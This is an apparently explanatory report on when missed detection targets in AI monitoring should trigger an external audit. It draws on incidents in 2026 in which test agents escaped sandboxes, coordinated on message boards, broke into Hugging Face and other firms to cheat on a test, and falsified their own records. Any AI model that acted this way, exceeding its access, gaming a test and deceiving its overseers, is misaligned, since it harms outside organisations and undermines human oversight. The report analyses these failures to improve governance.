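# When missed AI detection targets should trigger an external audit

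## What detection targets are and what escalation to an external audit means

AI developers monitor their systems for harmful behaviour, using automated software and staff who review what it flags. They may still miss a problem or notice it too late. A detection target is a limit that a developer sets in advance on how badly its monitoring may perform. It is usually a maximum average time between the start of an incident and when the developer recognises it. Some researchers want developers to decide beforehand what they will do if they miss a target, and one option is to bring in outside auditors.

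In the workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) propose guidelines for monitoring AI systems in public use. Guideline M1.3, in the appendix, concerns mean time to detection (MTTD), the average detection time over a set of incidents. They want organisations to set MTTD targets in proportion to each system's objectives and risks, and to review the targets periodically. Automated monitors should flag anomalous patterns of use and departures from expected behaviour, and alerts should move quickly up a structured chain. The paper covers escalation to an external audit in one sentence, at the end of the guideline, which says that organisations should set escalation rules, "such as external audits", for when MTTD exceeds the target.

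The proposal contains no number of hours, no deadline by which an audit must begin, no description of the auditors and no terms for what they may see. Sidhu and colleagues also don't specify how many incidents to average, or over what period, so a developer couldn't tell from M1.3 alone whether one slow detection counts as a miss. The audit is only an example in parentheses, so a rule that sends every late detection to a vice-president would fit the wording equally well. Sidhu and colleagues present their guidelines as starting points, so it would be unfair to fault them for these gaps, but anyone who wants a developer to act on M1.3 has to fill them.

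The works they cite for it don't help much. One is an article by Johnson and colleagues on real-time monitoring and response times. The other two are about AI, and neither connects an audit to slow detection. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapt incident response from cybersecurity to AI and want developers to identify incidents "as quickly as possible". They suggest that outside auditors could check that a review after an incident is accurate, or help test a repaired model before it goes back into service, but both jobs follow from the incident itself, however long the developer took to notice it. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, offer a scheme for classifying harms and mention audits only when they say that analyses of harm may contribute to "monitoring and audit strategies".

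### From alert to response

Monitoring of a deployed system works in layers. Fast filters and classifiers (models that sort content into permitted and suspect) screen the user's messages and the system's answers in real time. Slower classifiers, which use more computation, re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged. Other software periodically searches the logs for failures that the real-time classifiers can't catch.

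An alert from any of these layers is only a suspicion, so a person has to triage it, which means deciding whether it is a real incident, a false alarm, or approved activity that looks bad, such as a security test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest having a security operations centre do this, a team that typically works around the clock. The analyst might then pass a serious case to the centre's director, and the director to the company's chief information security officer. The response starts with containment, which can be as simple as disabling one user's account. The company then does the slower work of fixing the underlying fault, restoring service and working out why nobody foresaw the problem.

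Automated monitors miss many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Under another of the guidelines, developers should therefore treat reports from users, researchers and business partners as a separate detection layer. Whether a developer meets a detection target depends on when it learns of an incident, regardless of the source.

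### Measuring detection time

An incident's detection time runs from when it begins to when the developer recognises it. Both points need careful definition, as an invented case in *Deployment corrections* illustrates. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of a model's answers stop matching the questions, because one copy of the model has started hijacking requests meant for other copies to use their computing power. Once customers have marked more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential users. Analysts then study the strange requests, check with some customers, and conclude by 5 a.m. that a hack has occurred. A developer that wanted to report a short detection time could count only up to when the automatic limit tripped. If detection means that someone at the company has understood there is an incident, the detection time is closer to four hours.

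For $n$ incidents, where incident $i$ has onset $o_i$ and the developer recognises it at time $d_i$, the mean is

$$\text{MTTD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - o_i).$$

Suppose a developer has three incidents in a quarter and recognises them after 2, 7 and 63 hours. The mean time to detect (MTTD) is 72/3 = 24 hours. If the target is 12 hours, the developer has missed it, even though it detected two of the three incidents well within that time. A single slow detection can dominate the average when there are so few incidents, and an incident that nobody discovers isn't counted.

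The figure also depends on what the developer counts as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues find that existing definitions differ on whether near misses count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that led to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes events that nearly caused harm. If the 63-hour case above was a near miss, a developer using the OECD's definition would exclude it and report an MTTD of 4.5 hours. Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which changes $n$.

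Some harms have no clear onset. Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify (such as a broken arm or lost income), from intangible harm, such as discrimination or loss of trust. They describe how the Dutch tax authority, using a risk-prediction system, wrongly accused thousands of families, disproportionately immigrant ones, of childcare-benefit fraud. Each family's financial loss could be dated, but it is much less clear whether the unequal treatment began with the first wrongful accusation or once there were enough of them to form a pattern. M1.3 allows higher MTTDs in such categories, and the incident report form in the same paper lets the reporter mark a start date as known, estimated or unknown.

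### Targets other than time

Speed is only one thing a developer could set a target for. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, deals with how AI companies check the agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that they use for their own work. It recommends that companies publish the time lag between an attack and its detection, along with several shares:

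- the share of the agents' outputs that the company monitors at all;
- the share of synthetic attacks that get as far as a human reviewer, where a synthetic attack is a transcript that staff have constructed to contain the kind of harmful action they fear;
- the share of those that the reviewer then escalates.

The share of attacks that end in an escalation is the product of the shares at each stage. If a company monitors 90% of activity, its software passes 80% of monitored attacks to a person, and reviewers escalate 90% of the attacks they see, then about 65% of attacks are escalated (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). Even that figure assumes that real attacks resemble the synthetic ones and are no more common in the unmonitored tenth. A company can therefore do well against a target for one stage while the whole pipeline performs poorly. GovAI examined what companies had published and found that Anthropic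 reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those got past later filters to a human. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

A developer could also limit how long an alert may wait before a person looks at it. Measuring this wait is easy because it doesn't require estimating when the incident began, but the limit covers only incidents that set off an alert.

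Sidhu and colleagues propose tolerance bands for errors. Under their guideline M2.1, developers decide how many false alarms (false positives) and misses (false negatives) they will accept, and then record both. Making a monitor more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. At a million harmless exchanges a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives staff a thousand alerts to dismiss, and O'Brien and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue", in which reviewers come to assume that the next alert is false. Misses are harder to record because they produce no alert. The developer learns of a miss only if it surfaces later, for example through a complaint, or if staff planted the exchange as a test.

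The escalation sentence is in M1.3, and M2.1 has no equivalent. A developer whose monitoring misses half of all incidents but finds the other half within minutes would meet its MTTD target, so the external audit rule would never apply.

### Internal audits, external audits and reports to governments

To escalate a problem is to pass it to people with more authority or more independence. A trigger is a condition, written down in advance, under which the developer must take a stated step. In an example from incident response that O'Brien and colleagues give, the developer calls an emergency meeting and restricts access to a model if there is demonstrable evidence that somebody is using it to design a dangerous new pathogen. In the version of M1.3 that ends in an audit, the condition is a missed average and the step is the audit.

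In an internal audit, a company unit separate from the monitoring team examines that team's work. Its members know the systems and can start quickly, but they answer to the same employer.

In an external audit, people from outside an AI developer examine it using information that isn't public. Practitioners also call this a third-party assessment, evaluation or investigation, and its depth varies enormously. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) says that most outside evaluators so far have tested models through an external interface, usually before release. Such testing reveals little about whether a company's monitoring works. The paper argues for embedded assessments, which give evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, typically in its offices. Auditors investigating a missed detection target would probably need close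 to this level of access, because they must explain how an alert failed to appear or went unread.

When a developer reports to a government, it gives its own account of the event, and an outside examination follows only if the authority decides on one. Under the European Union's AI Act, the deadline for reporting a serious incident is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As Sidhu and colleagues describe these laws, the duty to report depends on the harm or danger involved, so slow detection alone doesn't trigger it.

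### Models that never leave the company

M1.3 covers a system from deployment to retirement, and Sidhu and colleagues explicitly exclude testing before release. The same question arises for models that a developer uses only inside the company, to write code, run experiments or help train other models. Charnock and colleagues focus on this internal use, partly because developers give their most capable models safety-critical work there, and partly because of incidents in 2026 in which models under internal testing broke into other companies' systems. Monitoring of internal agents is often "offline", meaning that software and staff review actions after the agent has taken them. A detection target would limit the resulting delay.

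There are roughly four answers to what should follow when a developer misses its target, whether the model is public or internal:

- Developers should deal with misses themselves and bring in outsiders when they see fit, much as Anthropic's safety policy now promises external evaluations "as appropriate".
- Developers should fix triggers in advance, along the lines of M1.3, so that a miss of a stated size obliges them to commission an external audit.
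- Auditors should be at work inside the company all the time, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, and turn to a targeted investigation when something serious happens.
- Legislators should make audits compulsory, as in Illinois's SB 315, under which large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

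## The 2026 incidents that developers' monitoring missed

Supporters of all four answers cite the same events. Between April and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were testing for hacking ability broke into the computers of outside organisations, and the developers took days or months to notice. OpenAI's case is the best documented because the company published a log timed to the minute and let outside researchers examine part of the evidence.

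### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text. They worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that weren't supposed to give them open internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, according to its technical report on the incident. Agents that got stuck began leaving each other messages on a shared server. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for a way to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board,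 about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

The dates below come from those two reports, with clock times in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent posts the first message on the improvised board. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, an OpenAI team sees board messages and forbidden internet access. |
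| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the shared server. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advise that the run needn't stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover the administrator-level compromise. OpenAI rebuilds the server. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new board. |
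| 11 July | At 04:38, agents extract the first confirmed data from Hugging Face's internal systems. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | At 12:03, a security tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Responders start stopping the tests at 17:37. |
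| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
| 29 July | Outside investigators agree terms with OpenAI and start work that evening. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports. |

OpenAI staff therefore had three chances to stop the agents before they got to Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the warning signs as ones that the company "missed and failed to act on", and "failed to act on" fits better than "missed". On 27 June the monitoring worked. The tool raised an alert and responders found the right explanation, but on-call staff then let the run continue. Faster detection wouldn't have changed that decision. Agents are supposed to attack things in this kind of test, so alarming behaviour may well have looked normal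 to the staff.

Information known to some staff also didn't reach everyone responsible for responding. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for handling the July outage didn't know about the message board, although another team had seen activity on it nearly six weeks earlier and responders had identified it again on 27 June. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

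The alert of 19 July had no visible link to Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection the next day, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. The programmer Simon Willison calls this a favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). This means OpenAI needed the victim's help to recognise what its own agents had done.

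### How long detection took

OpenAI's log is precise enough to calculate detection times, but they depend heavily on which moment is treated as the start and what counts as detection.

| Onset | Until staff first saw a signal (late May) | Until the alert of 19 July | Until OpenAI understood its role (20 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message on the board, 12 May | About 2 weeks | 68 days | 69 days |
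| First forbidden internet access, 26 May | A few days at most | 54 days | 55 days |
| First data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | Signal came about 45 days before onset | 8 days | 9 days |

If OpenAI had set a detection target of seven days, it would have met the target measured from the onset on 26 May to the first signal, but the 55 days from onset to 20 July would have been almost eight times the target.

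In the bottom row, if detection means seeing a signal, OpenAI detected the Hugging Face breach six weeks before it happened, so the time to detection is negative. A developer could average this with two other incidents that each took 20 days to detect, and report the resulting mean of about minus 1.7 days as an excellent result.

For the breach, nine days is the fairest figure, because nobody at OpenAI recognised the incident before 20 July. Hugging Face had shut the agents out within three days. But the nine-day figure leaves out the events of May and June, when stopping the agents would have been easiest. The administrator-level compromise of 26 June could also count as a separate incident. The first alert came within 28 hours, but responders took almost nine days to discover the compromise.

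An outsider couldn't have done any of these calculations in July. OpenAI (2026) did not mention the earlier signals in its first disclosure, on 21 July, and wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour, which limits only the wait after an alert. The company also now expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This second rule seems more useful, and it might have stopped the run on 27 June because that alert was real.

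OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but replaying a known incident is an easy test, because OpenAI describes using hindsight to make a monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The company is now drafting triggers for escalating cases of misbehaviour according to their severity. The steps it describes are for its own safety, security and research teams and don't include calling in an external auditor.

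### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published a proposal on 28 July for how independent researchers could investigate incidents like this one. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. It's unclear which side approached the other first, but OpenAI could have refused. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

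The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts, plus the full set of 1.2 million board entries, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

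OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. They traced a sample of messages to the agents that had written them and found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI did the same with a larger sample and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, for a third visit on 15 and 16 August. The final report is therefore based on six days of on-site work and about 1,300 transcripts.

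The extra days changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, in at least 7% of the transcripts, although the cases found were small tests. Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" during that visit. If OpenAI had held the investigators to the original two days, they would have had to describe the attack from less than a third of the evidence.

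Even the final records have gaps. The investigators took 100 random messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them, and the likely author of another six. Their transcripts thus covered nearly all the agents involved, but many of the transcripts were missing stretches of activity or broke off early. METR estimates that it had "a bit over 90%" of what the agents did on the board.

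The investigators also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request each dataset. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data. The investigators eventually got nearly complete transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but their remit didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

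Three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR says it caught Sol making errors, such as overlooking a large amount of data while drawing up a chart, and can't rule out that Sol misled the investigators on purpose.

For studying missed detection, though, the review's scope is a bigger limitation than its data. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the late-May signal. The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test, and excluded how well the safeguards had worked and how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation. So the investigators, who had more access than outsiders usually get, never examined why nothing came of a team's observation in May or why the run continued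 on 27 June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing those matters itself. It also hired the security company CrowdStrike, one of a group of experts assisting its lawyers, to validate key technical findings.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that a company with a great deal at stake chose both the investigators and what they saw. This describes the arrangement fairly, and Cotra has similarly written that the world shouldn't depend on companies volunteering for such scrutiny. OpenAI's handling of the data counts partly in its favour. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader dataset but also offered to continue with the existing one. OpenAI chose to continue because the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble. After the second visit, however, it supplied nearly complete transcripts, and it let the investigators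 publish the history of their requests. METR admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

### Anthropic, Meta and later cases

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that ran the test environments.

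In the most serious incident, a model took credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the package registry's automatic defences removed it. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, stopping once it concluded that the company was real.

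Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest happened in April, so its detection time was between 12 and 16 weeks. Anthropic hasn't given dates for the others. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic discovered the incidents through a proactive review, as it stresses, but news from a competitor prompted the search. The evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for months, and Anthropic found it within two days of starting to look. Until then, a rule based on Anthropic's average detection time could not have counted the incidents, because they had not been detected. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would include all the transcripts and some ability to run the models involved. In a later post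 about its security improvements, it still described that review as planned.

The public knows much less about Meta's case. In early August, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and altered its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident the same week. Irregular had run this test too, and it notified Meta, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. In a statement carried by The News, Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. No date for the break-in has been published, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. Meta promised to publish more once it had established the facts.

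More cases became public in the autumn, and Willison (2026) keeps a running list. Google learned in July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, again during a test by Irregular. It confirmed this in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it, and said it hadn't thought disclosure necessary because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time. For about two months, therefore, outsiders didn't know about the break-ins and couldn't ask how long Google had taken to detect them.

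Also in September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May and used public wikis as message boards. The Wikimedia Foundation then searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI agents that seem to have begun on 12 May. OpenAI's August log gives 26 May as the date of the first confirmed file that its agents wrote to an outside platform. If the same training runs were responsible, outsiders found activity two weeks earlier than the log did.

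OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention a missed detection target or a rule that required them to bring in auditors in their accounts of the summer's incidents, and neither does Meta in its short statements. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

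| Case | Was there a published detection target? | Was an external audit required? | Did one happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | None mentioned. OpenAI announced its 30-minute alert goal afterwards. | No. OpenAI agreed to one voluntarily. | Yes, by METR and Redwood, on the agents' behaviour. It didn't cover OpenAI's failure to act on earlier signals. |
| Anthropic's three incidents | None mentioned. | No requirement mentioned. | Anthropic announced plans for a METR review. |
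| Meta | None mentioned. | No requirement mentioned. | None announced. Meta said that it was investigating. |

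## The case for letting developers handle missed targets themselves

When a developer misses a detection target, its own staff are usually the only people who can find out why within days. They know which logs exist, which alerts tend to be false and who was on call. Anthropic's staff found their three incidents within two days of starting to look, whereas METR and Redwood needed three visits to OpenAI to get nearly complete transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, argues in its report on third-party assessments that outsiders can complement the work of internal teams but can't replace it, because those teams "possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes".

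Confidentiality is another reason to keep the work in-house. An explanation of why monitoring missed something also shows how to evade it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, warn that adversaries who understand specific safeguards can design attacks around them. The danger is greatest before the developer has fixed the gap, which is when an auditor called in over a missed target would be working.

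Defenders can also argue that people speak more freely when nobody is looking for a culprit. In a blameless review, a common practice in software engineering, staff reconstruct a failure on the assumption that their colleagues acted sensibly given what they knew. OpenAI's alert of 27 June seems well suited to such a review, because the reviewer needs to learn why letting the run continue seemed reasonable to the on-call staff. They would probably be more candid with a colleague than with an outsider who will publish a report. The argument is plausible, but it rests more on experience in other fields than on evidence from AI companies.

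OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This supports letting developers handle missed targets themselves, since OpenAI could learn quickly from failures its staff had recognised. But that didn't help with a failure they hadn't recognised, the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI connected to its agents on 20 July, the same day it published this account.

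Many misses will be minor, and an external audit of each one would take up the time of auditors who are in short supply. The Forum says that few outside organisations can assess advanced models rigorously and securely.

### What companies currently promise

Developers do include triggers in their safety frameworks, but the main ones depend on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Google's framework, as Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, allows for extra monitoring once tests suggest that a model could undermine human control. Neither condition depends on how well the developer's existing monitoring has worked.

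The Forum takes the same approach to outside assessors. It considers them particularly valuable when a model is near a capability threshold or when a developer is introducing a new safeguard, but it lets developers decide the timing and depth of the assessors' work. Under this guidance, a developer with poor monitoring and a moderately capable model would have little reason to bring in an assessor.

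Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers external review in its rules on Risk Reports, in which the company estimates the risks from its deployed models. Since April, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of these reports and approve the reviewers. The trust is outside Anthropic's management and has a role in choosing its directors. It could presumably use this power after a serious monitoring failure, but it doesn't have to, and the reviewers would examine a risk report that might contain little about the failure.

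The 30-minute goal in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is the closest thing to a detection target in these companies' announcements. It covers only the wait after an alert, and OpenAI doesn't say in that announcement what will happen if it misses the goal.

Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers to see what monitoring the developers commit to after release. The table shows how many companies described each practice explicitly, were vague about it or didn't mention it.

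| Practice | Explicit | Vague | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for reporting flaws (bug bounties) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Monitoring of the model's outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Adversarial testing (red teaming) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Internal escalation and whistleblowing | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing outputs back to the model | 2 | 0 | 9 |

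Practices that bring in outside reports are fairly common, but what companies do after receiving a report is much less clear. About half of the developers described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. OpenAI cited a response plan without operational details, and Google DeepMind's entry doesn't mention escalation or whistleblowing. None of the survey's 11 summaries mentions a limit on detection time or an external audit after a monitoring failure. The survey covers only public documents, so some companies may have stricter internal rules, but outsiders can't hold companies to unpublished rules.

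Some of this vagueness is defensible. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's rewritten policy, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. A developer that promised an external audit after every miss might drop the promise the first time it became inconvenient. But GovAI also observes that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

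### What OpenAI changed by itself

OpenAI's reforms after the Hugging Face incident are probably the best evidence for this position. Its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and on training runs for its most advanced models, and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. The company estimates this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release.

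By November, OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now takes place without internet access, and OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

No outside auditor ordered these reforms. OpenAI announced the new monitoring on 18 August, eight days before METR and Redwood published their findings, so waiting for an external report would have delayed it. But the reforms came nearly three months after an OpenAI team first saw agents using the internet without permission. Internal review of the signals in May and June hadn't led to changes on this scale, and the reforms followed a breach that Hugging Face had publicly disclosed.

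In September OpenAI added a process for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI says it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones will take longer. If the reviewers decide against disclosing a case, an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leadership.

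These deadlines limit how long OpenAI takes to report an incident after someone notices it. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes OpenAI's first six reports as covering behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. If both dates are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that incident and could still have met its disclosure deadline.

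### Who judges how serious the miss was

The main weakness of this position is that the people who missed an incident may also decide how much the miss matters. A small example is Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own compliance with its safety policy. Anthropic had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better tests, judged the risk minimal, and changed the interval to six months.

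Anthropic may well have been right that the miss was harmless. Three days is a short overrun, and a rushed test can be worse than a late one. The company also volunteered less flattering facts, including that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Still, it missed a limit, decided that the miss was harmless and then doubled the limit. If a developer did the same with a detection target, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the change was sensible or just convenient for the developer.

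Judgements of severity raise the same problem. OpenAI tested improved monitoring for its long-running model by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that the cases they missed were "all judged to be low-severity". In one of those cases, the model had tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. The attempt failed, which is a fair reason to rate it low, but a reviewer more interested in what the model was trying to do might have rated it higher. If a detection target covered only serious incidents, whether this case counted would depend on who rated it.

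### A separate reporting line

Defenders can answer that a separate team within the company could review missed targets. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers set up an internal audit function, as listed companies, financial firms and public bodies commonly do. A chief audit executive runs it separately from the teams that build models or keep them safe, and reports directly to the board. The executive proposes an audit plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board approves it.

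Auditors would examine monitoring, among other things. They would check whether logs capture the relevant activity, whether staff can act on alerts, and whether responders can contain an incident under real conditions. Gomez and colleagues include a sample plan that allots 80 days to auditing incident response. In their example of a finding, the company had deleted conversation records under its normal retention rules before investigators could use them. This could easily prevent a developer from working out when an incident began.

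The auditors could be employees, outside contractors or a mixture:

- Employees can see sensitive material without taking it outside the company, but critics may say that the company is "marking one's own homework". Staff who move over from technical teams also need a cooling-off period before they audit controls they helped to build.
- An outside firm brings experience and looks more independent, but the developer has to share more secrets with it.
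- In a co-sourced arrangement, a permanent audit executive keeps control of the work and hires specialists for particular audits. The most sensitive evidence can stay with employees.

Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house audit executive who can bring in specialists as needed. This gives up some of the secrecy that defenders value in exchange for credibility.

Companies in other industries typically audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues think that findings about AI developers can go out of date much sooner, but that constant audits would wear out the staff who answer the auditors' questions. They therefore suggest quarterly or twice-yearly audits of selected areas after certain events, such as a safety incident, an unexpected gain in a model's capabilities, or a model crossing a threshold set in advance. For a problem outside the schedule, the auditors could do a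 rapid review in six to eight weeks, which gives more limited assurance than a full audit. Their examples of what might prompt a rapid review include anomalies in monitoring or logging. They don't list missed detection targets, but a developer could easily add them.

An internal auditor could have examined OpenAI's decision to let the run continue on 27 June, which fell outside METR and Redwood's remit. With the board's backing, the auditor could have asked the on-call staff about it directly and started in early July, before the agents reached Hugging Face.

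But a rapid internal review wouldn't necessarily be quicker than an external one. METR and Redwood published four weeks after they began, about half the upper estimate for the internal review. Developers' speed is a good reason to leave containment and urgent repairs to them, but a weaker reason to let them investigate alone afterwards.

The separate reporting line also solves only part of the conflict of interest. It protects the auditor from the head of monitoring, whose work is under review, but not from a board that would rather avoid bad publicity or a delayed release. The board also needn't publish what it learns. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that outside organisations had begun evaluating its safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. This was voluntary, so it is consistent with leaving the decision to developers, but it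 suggests that OpenAI sees value in a check its own staff can't provide.

Gomez and colleagues want to reserve unscheduled reviews for "genuinely material developments", because too many would exhaust both the auditors and the teams they examine. Somebody inside the company must therefore decide whether a missed target is material enough to start a review before anyone has investigated it. An audit executive is a better person to decide than the head of the monitoring team, but will often have to rely on that team's first account of what went wrong.

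## The case for triggers fixed in advance

An executive who must judge whether a missed target is material does so just after the monitoring team has failed, when lawyers are probably involved and a release may depend on the answer. Supporters of fixed triggers want the developer to make this decision months earlier, when nobody knows which team will miss its target or how embarrassing the miss will be. If a miss later meets the agreed condition, the developer has to call in the auditor, and its managers can dispute only the facts of the miss.

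Auditors are also scarce, so it makes sense to send them where monitoring has measurably failed.

Charnock and colleagues make versions of both arguments in discussing event-based assessments. Developers who choose the timing may invite evaluators mainly when they expect a good result. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers and evaluators instead agree beforehand on a list of events that trigger an assessment. Their examples include a major gain in capability, new tools for a model in use, changes to monitoring or to agents' permissions, a serious incident, and evidence that a safety control has failed. They don't mention missed detection targets, but a bad enough miss is surely evidence that a control has failed.

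Their version requires the developer only to notify the evaluator when the event occurs. The two then decide together whether a review is needed and how broad it should be, so a developer could comply fully and still argue its way out of an audit. M1.3 is stricter on this point, at least if the escalation rule it calls for names an audit as the consequence.

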